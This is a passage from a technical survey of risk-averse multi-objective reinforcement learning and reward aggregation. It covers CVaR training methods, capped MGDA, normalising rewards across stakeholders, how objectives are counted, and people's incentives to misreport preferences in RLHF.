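Any non-negative $u$ that satisfies these flow equations corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $u(s,a)/\sum_{a'} u(s,a')$. Once these probabilities are fixed, the equations have only one solution for the number of visits to each state, because $\gamma$ is below 1.

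This is also why a learner that chooses between two policies by a coin toss doesn't need to remember the toss. Suppose one policy has an occupancy of 8 in some state and always turns left there, while another has an occupancy of 2 and always turns right. A fair coin gives average occupancies of 4 for left and 1 for right. These averages still satisfy the flow equations, so a single policy that chooses actions in each state in proportion to their average occupancies gets the same scores as the coin toss. In this state, it turns left with probability 0.8.

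Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine the flow equations with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR. With a share $\beta$ of the mean mixed in, the problem is to choose $u$, $\eta$ and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ to maximise

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J_i + (1-\beta)\left(\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\right)$$

subject to the flow equations, $u \ge 0$, $z_i \ge 0$ and $z_i \ge \eta - J_i$. Each $z_i$ stands for the shortfall $\max(0, \eta - J_i)$. The last two constraints keep $z_i$ from being smaller than the shortfall, and a larger value would only lower the total, so at the optimum the two are equal (for $\beta < 1$). Everything in the problem is linear, and standard software can solve it in polynomial time. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. They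 also note that the same problem with value at risk in place of CVaR is NP-hard.

The solver also produces the reward weights, which were not known in advance. Each constraint $z_i \ge \eta - J_i$ has a multiplier $\mu_i$, which measures how much the optimum would change if the constraint were loosened slightly. Linear programming theory gives $0 \le \mu_i \le (1-\beta)/(\alpha n)$ and $\sum \mu_i = 1-\beta$, so the multipliers are CVaR weights scaled by $1-\beta$. The optimal policy maximises the fixed weighted sum of the $J_i$ with weights $\beta/n + \mu_i$.

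The taxi from the previous section can complete three rides in neighbourhood A, two in B or one in each. With two objectives and no mean mixed in, the cap on each weight is $1/(2\alpha)$, or 1 if that is smaller. For tail shares below 5/6, the best policy is still the mixture that scores 1.2 in both neighbourhoods, which requires weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. Above 5/6, the cap is below 0.6, so B can't get enough weight. The best policy then serves only A, and B's score falls from 1.2 to 0.

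### A policy gradient with a threshold

Most environments are too large for a linear programme, or nobody knows their transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximise the same mixture of mean and CVaR with a *policy gradient*, which estimates from sampled behaviour how a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would change its score. Each round has five steps:

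1. Run the current policy and record the resulting paths, or rollouts.
2. Compute the return of every rollout under each of the $n$ reward functions, and average over rollouts to estimate $J_1, \dots, J_n$.
3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that maximises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The formula is piecewise linear in $\eta$ with corners at the scores, so it is enough to try the $n$ estimated scores.
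4. Give each objective the weight $w_i = \frac{\beta}{n} + \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha n}\,\mathbf{1}(J_i \le \eta)$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for objectives at or below the threshold and 0 for the rest.
5. Change the parameters in the direction $\sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta J_i$.

The last step is ordinary training on a weighted sum of the rewards, so it works with any standard policy gradient algorithm. The gradient can be computed holding $\eta$ fixed, even though $\eta$ moves when the policy changes, because $\eta$ already maximises the formula and a small shift in it has no first-order effect. This method uses every rollout because the tail consists of objectives, whereas methods that apply CVaR to outcomes discard most of a batch.

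The weights in step 4 are inexact when there are few objectives. With five objectives and a tail share of 0.3, CVaR gives the lowest score a weight of 0.67 and the next lowest 0.33, but the indicator gives both 0.67. With a tail share of 0.1, the indicator gives the lowest score a weight of 2, although no weight should exceed 1. A mixture meant to weight the mean and the minimum equally then puts one third of its weight on the mean and two thirds on the minimum. Giving the objective at the threshold only the weight left over from the objectives below it corrects the error, which is negligible with thousands of reward functions.

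A more serious difficulty is that the weights switch abruptly. If the taxi serves A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the scores are $3p$ and $2(1-p)$. Under the minimum, the gradient with respect to $p$ is 3 when $p$ is below 0.4 and −2 when $p$ is above 0.4. The gradient does not shrink near the optimum, so with a constant step size of 0.05, each update raises $p$ by 0.15 or lowers it by 0.10, and the learner repeatedly overshoots.

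Javed and colleagues found training unstable when almost all the weight was on CVaR. In one navigation task, a policy trained on pure CVaR had both a lower mean and a lower CVaR than one trained with 20% of the weight on the mean. They suspect that the indicator's switching is responsible, but replacing CVaR with the smooth entropic operator gave similar results, so it may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the instability is a practical reason to keep some weight on the mean, in addition to the Pareto improvements that pure CVaR can miss.

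### A game over the weights

Another way to train on CVaR is to treat the lowest weighted average as a game:

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in W_\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^n w_i J_i(\pi).$$

One player, the learner, chooses the policy. The other, the adversary, chooses the weights and tries to make the weighted score low. The adversary starts with equal weights, and after each improvement of the policy it multiplies every weight by a factor that is larger for lower scores:

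$$v_i = \frac{w_i\,e^{-\delta J_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\delta J_j}}.$$

The step size $\delta$ sets how quickly the weights change. Without a cap, $v$ is the new weighting. If there is a cap, the adversary lowers any weight above it to the cap and shares the excess among the other weights in proportion to their size, repeating this until no weight exceeds the cap. The result is $w_i = \min(\text{cap}, c\,v_i)$, with $c$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. Finding $c$ takes little more computation than sorting the weights.

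Policy A from the example with five stakeholders scores 10 for four of them and 0 for the fifth. With $\delta = 0.3$, one update without a cap raises the fifth stakeholder's weight from 0.2 to 0.83 and lowers the others to 0.04 each. If the policy stays the same, a second update raises the fifth weight to 0.99, and the learner then trains almost entirely on that stakeholder's reward function. With a tail share of 0.4, the cap is 0.5, so the first update gives the fifth stakeholder a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.125. Further updates with the same policy don't change these weights, so half of the training signal still comes from the other four.

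As $\delta$ grows, this game approaches the policy gradient with corrected weights, because the adversary moves all the weight it can to the lowest score, then to the next lowest, within a single round. With a smaller $\delta$, the weights depend on many past rounds, so one noisy batch of rollouts has less influence.

The guarantees apply to averages over the rounds. The taxi's best response is to serve only A when A's weight is above 0.4 and only B when it is below 0.4. A learner that always gives its best response may therefore never find the balanced policy in any one round, but over many rounds it serves A about 40% of the time. To get the balanced scores, the designer can deploy a policy drawn at random from the training history. The algorithm of Curi and colleagues also returns the model from a randomly chosen round. Averaging neural networks' parameters is not a safe substitute, because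 the averaged network need not have the average scores.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, analyse the game for a model that must perform well on $n$ data distributions. They minimise either the largest loss or the average of the $k$ largest, which is CVaR with tail share $\alpha = k/n$. After $T$ rounds, the distance from the optimum is of order $\sqrt{\log n / T}$ for the largest loss and $\sqrt{\log(n/k)/T}$ for CVaR. Since $n/k = 1/\alpha$, the rounds needed for CVaR at a fixed tail share do not grow with the number of objectives. With 1,000 objectives and a tail share of 0.1, these bounds imply that CVaR needs about a third as many rounds as the largest loss. Both results assume convex losses. Scores are linear in occupancy measures, so this assumption holds for small known environments,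 but it does not hold for neural network policies.

Each of those rounds uses one sample from every distribution, so the total amount of data still grows linearly with $n$. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) gives a lower bound showing that linear growth is unavoidable for the largest loss. That bound concerns distributions with separate data, where a sample from one gives no information about the others. If the objectives are reward functions that a computer can evaluate, a single rollout provides an estimate for all of them, so the linear growth is in reward evaluations rather than in rollouts. If each reward comes from asking a different person, the amount of data to collect again grows linearly with $n$.

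When evaluating all $n$ objectives is too expensive, the learner can sample a few, but uniform sampling works badly when the tail share $\alpha$ is small. Curi and colleagues explain why in the case of training examples. Only a share $\alpha$ of the sampled examples are in the tail and contribute a gradient, and the formula multiplies those gradients by $1/\alpha$. At a tail share of 0.1, nine in ten evaluations contribute nothing to the update, and the gradients from the rest are multiplied by ten.

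Their solution is to let the adversary do the sampling. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), which re-implements the method as a comparison, describes a sampler that first picks a subset of $k$ examples, favouring those with high losses, and then draws uniformly from the subset. This enforces the cap by keeping each example's probability at or below $1/k$. The sampler starts out uniform, so training begins with the mean and moves towards CVaR as evidence about the losses accumulates. The guarantee is weaker because the sampler receives only the losses of the examples it draws. With $N$ examples, its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best fixed weighting, can be of order $\sqrt{T N \log N}$ over $T$ rounds.

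### Capped MGDA

The *multiple gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) applies the minimum to improvements in the scores instead of to the scores themselves. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of score $i$ with respect to the policy's parameters. A small step in direction $d$ changes score $i$ at the rate $\langle g_i, d\rangle$, and MGDA chooses the direction that makes the smallest of these rates as large as possible, with a penalty on long steps. Hu and colleagues replace the minimum with CVaR. In terms of scores, their direction maximises

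$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\langle g_1,d\rangle,\dots,\langle g_n,d\rangle\big) - \tfrac12\|d\|^2.$$

Writing CVaR as a lowest weighted average turns this into a problem about weights. For a fixed weighting, the best direction is $\sum w_i g_i$, and the value is half its squared length. The adversary wants this value to be small, so

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i g_i, \qquad w \text{ minimises } \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n w_i g_i\Big\| \text{ over } W_\alpha.$$

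The method therefore looks for the shortest vector among the allowed weighted averages of the gradients. MGDA allows all weightings, and *capped MGDA* allows only those with no weight above $1/(\alpha n)$.

Hu and colleagues state that CVaR becomes the mean once the tail share $\alpha$ reaches $1 - 1/n$, but their cap formula gives a limit of $\alpha = 1$. At a tail share of $1 - 1/n$, the cap is $1/(n-1)$, so the adversary can put equal weight on the $n-1$ lowest scores and none on the highest, and CVaR is the average of those $n-1$ scores. As the tail share rises further, the highest score's weight becomes $1 - (n-1)/(\alpha n)$, which reaches the equal share $1/n$ only at $\alpha = 1$. For nine scores of 0 and one of 10, the mean is 1, while CVaR is 0 at a tail share of 0.9 and 0.53 at 0.95.

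The convergence proof uses the fact that CVaR never exceeds the mean. For the chosen direction $d$, the CVaR of the rates of improvement equals $\|d\|^2$, so the mean score improves at a rate of at least $\|d\|^2$. If the gradients are Lipschitz with constant $L$, a step of size $1/L$ raises the mean score by at least $\|d\|^2/(2L)$. If the mean score can rise by at most $B$ in total, the shortest direction found in $t$ steps has length at most $\sqrt{2LB/t}$. This bound shrinks at the rate $O(1/\sqrt{t})$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The proof requires exact gradients, but policy gradients are always noisy, and Hu and colleagues leave noisy gradients to future work.

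The method converges to a *Pareto-stationary* point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. This is a much weaker property than having a high minimum or a high CVaR. In the taxi example, the gradients with respect to $p$ are 3 for A and −2 for B at every $p$. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 make them cancel, so MGDA never moves, even if it starts at $p = 0.9$, where B scores only 0.2. If the weights are capped below 0.6, the gradients can't cancel, and the learner moves towards serving only A. The weights depend on how the gradients conflict, not on who is badly served, so the other three methods are better suited to a designer who wants to protect the lowest score.

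Capping also removes one of MGDA's guarantees. A sufficiently small MGDA step never lowers any score, since the smallest rate of improvement is $\|d\|^2$. With a cap, some scores may fall, and Hu and colleagues observed stronger conflicts at smaller caps.

The cap is useful when one of the gradients is malicious. Hu and colleagues tested this in federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. They gave each of ten clients 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They sorted the images by class before dividing them into blocks, so each client had a different mix of classes and could be missing some. In every round, an attacker picked a client at random and submitted the reverse of that client's gradient plus a little noise. The table gives the average test accuracy across the clients after 1,000 rounds.

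| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.541 |
| MGDA | 0.211 |
| Capped MGDA, cap 0.1 | 0.515 |
| Best other method in the comparison | 0.515 |

MGDA fails because it chooses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, and two opposite gradients almost cancel when each has a weight of one half. The model then barely changes. If each weight is capped at 0.1, the opposing pair can receive at most a fifth of the total weight. Without an attacker, the two methods performed about equally well.

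Cutting MGDA's weights after calculating them did not work as well as including the cap in the calculation. Suppose two gradients that cancel each other each get a weight of one half. Cutting both weights to 0.2 afterwards leaves two gradients that still cancel and almost nothing else, whereas including a cap of 0.2 in the calculation forces at least 0.6 of the weight onto the other gradients.

The experiment shows that unlimited weights are dangerous, but it is weak evidence for or against a tail share between the minimum and the mean. With ten clients and one attacker there are eleven gradients, so equal weights would be 0.091 and a cap of 0.1 is nearly plain averaging. Accuracy also improved steadily as the cap fell. The comparison doesn't include the plain mean, which might have done just as well, since the reversed gradient would only have cancelled one client's contribution. An attacker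 who submitted a very large gradient would be a better test of the difference between capped MGDA and the mean, because capped MGDA could give that gradient zero weight even at a cap of 0.1, while the mean would still give it 0.091.

### What more objectives cost

The table shows how the work grows with $n$ when a computer can evaluate every reward function on the same rollouts.

| Method | Experience needed | Computation |
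|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | None, but a complete model of the environment | One more variable and one more constraint per objective |
| Policy gradient | Does not grow with $n$ for a given number of rollouts | $n$ evaluations of each rollout, then one combined gradient |
| Game with an adversary | The same, if every rollout informs all objectives | $n$ evaluations, or fewer with sampling, then one combined gradient |
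| Capped MGDA | The same | $n$ separate gradients and a quadratic problem in $n$ weights |

In the linear programme, each new constraint has a coefficient for each state-action pair. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 objectives, the scores need up to 400,000 coefficients. This is manageable, so the number of states is usually more limiting than the number of objectives.

Capped MGDA starts to need a lot of compute and memory at far fewer objectives when the policy is a large neural network. Comparing the gradients with each other takes on the order of $n^2$ inner products for $n$ objectives, and a straightforward implementation keeps all the gradients in memory. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 objectives, the gradients contain 100 billion numbers. The policy gradient and the game avoid this because they combine the rewards before computing the gradient.

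### Leaving the tail share open

All four methods require the tail share to be set before training starts. Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that a non-linear rule for combining rewards normally requires retraining whenever its parameters change. To reduce the computation, they turn the problem into a series of sub-problems with linear weights. They also propose a nearly training-free version that combines policies already optimised for individual objectives. Their rules are weighted power means, but changing the tail share of CVaR normally requires retraining too.

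*Imprecise learning*, the approach behind the adjustable model in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, avoids retraining by making the CVaR level an input. In principle, a sufficiently flexible model trained on any mixture of levels that covers the whole range will be optimal at each of them. A real model has limited capacity, and improving it at one level may make it worse at another. The algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

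1. Sample several levels, run the model at each, and compute the gradient of the corresponding CVaR.
2. Choose the mixture of levels whose average gradient is shortest, as in MGDA but with levels in place of objectives.
3. Update the model with that mixture. With exact gradients and a suitable step size, the update makes performance worse at no level and better at some.

On the bike rental data, a model that took the level as an input but trained on uniformly drawn levels fell short of the best achievable result by up to 0.72. That was worse than imprecise learning and slightly worse than training only for the worst case, so making the level an input was not enough by itself, and the choice of mixture also mattered.

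Another test used handwritten digits whose colour predicted the correct label in most but not all training environments. The table gives percent accuracy when colour perfectly predicts the label in the usual way, when it is uninformative, and when the relationship is reversed.

| Model | Common clue | No clue | Reversed clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the average | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Trained on the worst case | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
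| Adjustable | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The adjustable model comes close to the better of the two specialised models at both extremes. However, its results depend on setting a suitable level for each environment, low for the common clue and high for the other two, and an operator may not know which environment applies. The paper lists two limitations: operators may struggle to state how cautious they want to be, and training for a continuum of levels takes more computation. Training a policy this way would also need more experience, because the policy behaves differently at each level, so every sampled level would need its own rollouts, each evaluated under all $n$ reward functions.

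Designers can instead train a few separate policies and let someone choose among them. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, do this for power means with $p$ from minus infinity (the minimum) to 1 (the mean). They build a *portfolio*, a set of policies in which at least one achieves a chosen fraction $f$ of the best possible value for each $p$ in the range. Their method requires all rewards to be positive.

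The first policy is optimal for $p_0 = -\ln n/\ln(1/f)$. At $p_0$, the power mean is at most $1/f$ times the lowest score, so the policy is also good enough for every smaller $p$. With 12 objectives and $f = 0.9$, $p_0$ is about −24. The algorithm then uses repeated halving to find a larger value $q$ up to which the same policy remains good enough. Because power means rise with $p$, it is enough that the policy's value at the current $p$ is at least $f$ times the best value at $q$. The algorithm trains the next policy at $q$ and repeats the search from there until it has covered the range up to 1.

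The portfolio's size is at most proportional to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/f)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. It does not depend on the number of objectives, $n$, because each new policy corresponds to the best achievable value rising by a certain factor, and the total rise is at most a factor of $\kappa$. The number of optimisations does depend on $n$, but only through $\ln \ln n$.

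In experiments on three problems, Kim and colleagues never needed more than ten policies. One problem was to divide aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. Two policies achieved at least 90% of the best value for every $p$ tested, and four achieved 99.8%. Five policies optimised for randomly chosen values of $p$ achieved only 89% on average. Finding the four policies took 43 optimisations, most of them to choose the next value of $p$ to optimise for. A heuristic reached 92% with two optimisations, and three more didn't improve it. Each optimisation only picked the best from a finite set of policies trained beforehand. If each had been a full training run, 43 might have taken too much computation.

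The same construction works for CVaR. With positive scores, the best achievable CVaR rises continuously with the tail share, from the best minimum at $1/n$ to the best mean at 1, and these properties are enough for the covering argument. If scores lie between 1 and 10 and $f$ is 0.9, at most 22 policies are needed for any number of objectives, and far fewer may be enough. In the example with three policies and five stakeholders, C by itself achieves at least 80% of the best CVaR at every tail share. Its percentage is lowest under the minimum, where it scores 4 and B scores 5.

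A percentage of the best value is meaningful only if zero is a natural reference point. If the designer added 100 to every score, policy A would also achieve 95% of the best minimum (100 out of 105), but it would serve the fifth stakeholder as badly as before.

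## Making scores comparable and counting objectives

The operators and training methods described so far all treat a point under one objective as equal to a point under any other. By the shift and scaling axioms, changing every score from $x_i$ to $ax_i + b$, with $a > 0$, does not change which policy is best, but changing the scores of only one objective can.

### One objective in a different unit

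In the example with five stakeholders, policy B has the highest minimum and policy A has the highest mean. Suppose a change of unit triples the fifth stakeholder's scores, so that A, B and C give 0, 15 and 12 instead of 0, 5 and 4. Policy C now has the highest minimum (8), the highest mean (9.2) and the highest CVaR at every tail share, although neither the policies nor anyone's preferences have changed.

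The only coherent operators without this weakness return the score of one fixed objective and ignore the rest. To see why, take positive scores and suppose that rescaling individual objectives never changes the ranking. A score vector $x$ ranks equal to the vector in which every score is $\rho(x)$. Multiplying each objective $i$ by its own factor $d_i$ must preserve this tie, so

$$\rho(d_1x_1,\dots,d_nx_n)=\rho(x)\,\rho(d_1,\dots,d_n).$$

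A monotone operator with this property must be a product of powers, $x_1^{a_1}\cdots x_n^{a_n}$. Such a product violates the shift axiom unless one exponent is 1 and the others are 0.

*Nash welfare* is the product with equal powers. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it for a policy as the product of its expected returns. Tripling one person's scores triples the product for every policy, so the ranking stays the same. Fan and colleagues point out that a designer therefore doesn't need to tune the relative scales of the rewards. The product does depend on the zero point, as the table shows.

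| Operator | Original choice | Fifth person's scores tripled | 5 points added to fifth person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | B | C | C |
| Mean | A | C | A |
| Product | C | C | A |

Better data about people's preferences may not provide a common unit for comparing their rewards. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, note that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest total reward across people, but never changes that person's own best policy. We therefore can't tell from people's behavior whose rewards are larger. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), even a complete record of someone's preferences between lotteries over paths does not determine the scale of their reward function.

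Reward models learned from comparisons have a unit, but a questionable one. Researchers usually fit these models by assuming that the odds of choosing one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in reward. If one person picks an answer 90% of the time and another picks it 99% of the time, the fitted differences are about 2.2 and 4.6. The second person may just be more consistent, rather than caring twice as much.

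### Normalising by range or standard deviation

A common repair is to rescale each objective so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Alamdari and colleagues normalise rewards in this way. If $m_i$ is the lowest score that any available policy gets under objective $i$, and $M_i$ is the highest, the normalised score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\frac{J_i(\pi)-m_i}{M_i-m_i}.$$

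Units and zero points no longer matter. The minimum now ranks C highest of the three policies, because C's lowest normalised score is 0.5, while A and B each give somebody a score of 0.

However, the result now depends on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose there is also a policy D that gives the first four stakeholders 6 each and the fifth −45, so it is no better than B for anyone. The fifth stakeholder's range grows from 5 points to 50, so their 0 under policy A becomes a normalised score of 0.9. Maximising the minimum then selects A, the worst of the original three policies for the fifth stakeholder.

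Normalising by range also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. A person whose scores run from 7.0 to 7.1 counts as much as one whose scores run from 0 to 10. This is a reasonable default when the units are arbitrary, but it removes real differences in how much people stand to lose.

Developers of generative models often divide instead by the standard deviation across a group of outputs for the same prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a pass-or-fail checklist for whether an image matches its prompt with a learned measure of what people like. The reward that varies more would dominate a plain sum, so the method standardises each reward before adding them. Training an image model on either reward alone made the other worse, while training on the standardised combination improved both. This comparison is with single-reward training, so it doesn't show how much of the gain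 came from standardising.

Dividing by the standard deviation penalises rare failures heavily. If 99% of answers pass a safety check, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so failing lowers the standardised score by 10 points. If half pass a formatting check, the standard deviation is 0.5 and failing lowers the score by 2 points. These penalties change as the policy improves. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that shifting averages and variances early in training make the updates oscillate, and it fixes both at the values measured on the starting model. The relative weights of the objectives then stay constant, but they depend on how the starting model scored rather than on how important anyone considers each objective.

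Standardising also subtracts the group's average, which undermines the minimum and CVaR. If all the sampled answers serve an objective equally badly, they all score 0 on it after standardising, just as they would if they all served it equally well.

Multiplying scores also causes a problem, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommender system that ranks lists of items, normalises each objective by its range within a group of sampled lists and then takes a weighted geometric mean. The worst list on any objective gets a 0, so the method raises very low scores to a small positive floor. The choice of floor can change which list scores highest. Suppose three lists have normalised scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), and the objectives have equal weights. With a floor of 0.01, the first two lists have a geometric mean of 0.1 and the balanced list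 wins with 0.3. With a floor of 0.1, the first two score about 0.32 and beat the balanced list.

### Gains over a baseline

Subtracting a baseline policy's score from each objective sets zero at the point where a person neither gains nor loses. For example, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures each person's welfare relative to choosing at random between two options. Subtraction doesn't put the scores in a common unit, since tripling someone's scores also triples their gains.

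With the minimum, the choice of baseline can determine which policy is selected. Policies A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so moving from any of them to another lowers at least one score. If one of the three is the baseline, its lowest gain is 0 and the others' are negative, so maximizing the minimum gain always selects the baseline. If the baseline is instead a random choice among the three, the lowest gains are −3 for A, −2.33 for B and 0 for C, so the same rule selects C.

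A designer can also use the baseline as a constraint, maximising a weighted sum of gains while requiring that nobody falls too far below it. If nobody may fall below the baseline at all, the constraint doesn't depend on the unit of each person's scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several limits using the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Maximising total welfare without a limit left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. The limits prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and limits closer to the baseline lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for this reduction.

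### Regret against each objective's best policy

Regret measures how far each objective's score falls below its score under its own best policy. The largest regret in the five-stakeholder example is 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so minimising it selects C, whereas maximising the minimum score selects B. Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't change the regrets, but multiplying the fifth stakeholder's scores by 5 raises C's largest regret to 5 and makes B the choice. Regret also depends on which policies are available. Adding a policy that gave the fifth stakeholder 9 and everyone else 0 would also raise C's largest regret to 5 and make B the choice, even though the new policy, with a largest regret of 10, would never be chosen itself.

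*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies this rule to language models. Regret is useful here because comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine rewards only up to a constant, which may differ between prompts and between groups. This makes the lowest raw score arbitrary, but regret subtracts one score from another on the same prompts, so the constant cancels.

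Their method first sorts annotators into types by their choices and trains a policy for each type. A type's reward for an answer depends on how much more likely its own policy makes that answer than the starting model does. The method then trains a single policy for everyone through a game over the weights, like the one in the previous section but with types in place of objectives and regrets in place of losses. In each round, it trains the common policy on a few batches of comparisons, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to highly weighted types. It then sets each type's weight in proportion to $e^{\eta R_k}$, where $R_k$ is the type's regret relative to its own policy and $\eta$ controls how strongly regret affects the weights.

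The researchers tested this on simulated annotators. In one test the annotators were based on opinion polls from four countries, and in the other on invented personalities. The table gives the largest regret of any type.

| Method | Opinion polls | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One policy trained on all comparisons | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Even mixture of the types' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

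Protecting the worst-served type lowered the average regret across types from 0.99 to 0.43 on the polls and from 1.40 to 1.30 on the personalities, compared with training one policy on all comparisons. However, the evaluation uses the same inferred types and learned rewards as the training, so it would not detect mistakes in sorting into types. Regrets are also still not in comparable units across types, because a type that chooses more consistently gets larger rewards and therefore larger regrets.

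### Copies, weights and mergers

Even with a common unit, the result depends on how many entries represent each interest. If a designer lists the fifth stakeholder twice, the means become 6.67 for A, 5.67 for B and 7 for C, so the best option by the mean changes from A to C. The best option by the minimum is still B, because duplicating an entry doesn't change the lowest score. By CVaR with a tail share of 0.4, the best option changes from C to B, because the stakeholder's two entries now fill most of the tail.

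*Prior weights* make this choice explicit. They are non-negative numbers $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that sum to 1 and set how much each objective counts before its score is known. CVaR then averages the worst-scoring objectives whose prior weights add up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(x)=\min_w\sum_{i=1}^n w_ix_i,\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad\sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1.$$

Equal prior weights of $1/n$ give each objective the usual cap of $1/(\alpha n)$. An objective with a prior weight of at least $\alpha$ can receive all the weight. If two copies of an objective split its original prior weight, CVaR doesn't change. Listing the fifth stakeholder twice and giving all six entries equal weight instead raises that person's prior weight from 1/5 to 1/3. At a tail share of 0.4, this raises the cap on their weight from 0.5 to 0.83.

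Merging objectives can also change the result under the minimum. Suppose the designer treats the fourth and fifth stakeholders as one household and uses their average score. The lowest scores are now 5 for A, 5.5 for B and 6 for C, so the option with the highest minimum changes from B to C. Merging removes from the weight set every weighting that gives the two stakeholders different weights, so it is equivalent to applying a different coherent operator to the original five scores, one that protects the fifth stakeholder less. The mean doesn't change if the household keeps the weight of two people.

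A designer can choose how to count objectives without noticing. Listing a company's users by country, by age group or one by one determines which groups or individuals can make up the tail, the lowest scores that conditional value at risk averages. If a checklist has ten items on formatting and one on safety, the mean gives formatting ten elevenths of the weight.

Voting theorists have studied similar problems. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) discusses *false-name-proofness*, meaning that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. The mean and CVaR lack this property when every account counts equally. Exact copies don't affect the minimum, but a fake account that reports something new can. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies near-copies of answers rather than of people and gives cases where these distort standard reinforcement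 learning from human feedback.

### Exaggerated losses

If people report their own scores, an operator that favours the worst-off gives them a reason to seem badly off. With true scores, the minimum selects policy B, which gives the first stakeholder 6, while C would give them 9. Reporting 3 for B instead of 6 makes C win. Reporting −1 for both B and C makes A win, so the first stakeholder gets 10 and the fifth, whom the rule was meant to protect, gets their worst outcome, 0. If all reports must lie between 0 and 10, the second lie can only produce a tie.

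Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that people can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a language model on the lowest score across groups. Answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two annotators, and answer B is worth 0.75 to the first annotator and 0.375 to the second. MaxMin-RLHF selects A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike a feature that only A has, their reported score for A falls to 0 and the method selects B.

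The best way to misreport one's values depends on the operator. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) examines a rule that maximises the total reported value by giving each item to whoever reports the highest value for it. Under this rule, claiming the highest possible value for everything can help a person and never hurts them. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) finds that under a rule that equalises people's reported benefits, it pays to understate the value of one's own share and overstate the value of what others receive.

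Normalising the reports doesn't stop people from gaining by lying. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) requires each person's values to add up to 1 and proves that every method that always maximises the lowest benefit is *obviously manipulable*, meaning someone can find a profitable lie just by comparing the best or worst cases of lying and telling the truth. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) proves that when groups vote on a set of yes-or-no questions, no rule that always protects the worst-off voter can also make honesty the best strategy for everyone.

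*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one language model, which is trained to maximise the sum of their normalised rewards while staying close to the starting model. If a group prefers some answers to others but places at least some value on all of them, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. In experiments with Llama 2, simulated groups also gained by overstating their size or by subtracting part of the other group's reward from their own. The researchers selected from a fixed set of blended models instead of retraining for each false report, so the size of the gains in full training is uncertain.

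Sun and colleagues remove the incentive by charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others. Calculating the exact charges takes an extra training run for every group. The method also requires the objective to be a sum, so it doesn't work for the minimum or Nash welfare.

The gain from lying may be too small to matter. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) simulated 100 voters dividing a budget among 10 projects. Under the Nash rule, voters could often gain by lying, but the best lie improved a voter's result by less than 20% on average. Another rule allowed very large gains.

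Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate by asking people only which of two options they prefer, not how strongly. They prove that answering honestly is then the best strategy under any voting rule in which extra support for an option never counts against it. On four datasets, including choices about kidney allocation and food donations, one such rule lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare. But in the worst case the loss has no limit, because a majority with a weak preference can outvote a few people who would suffer badly. The minimum and CVaR could protect those few, but only if people can report how much they stand to lose.

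## When the reward functions are rival guesses about one goal

When an assistant has several guesses about what its one user wants, at most one of them is right. If each guess has a probability, the mean weighted by those probabilities is the policy's expected true score. CVaR with a tail share of 0.05 is the expected true score if the right guess is among those under which the policy scores lowest, which together have a probability of 5%. A small tail share therefore expresses caution about being wrong rather than concern for fairness, because the guesses are all about the same user and don't represent different people's interests.

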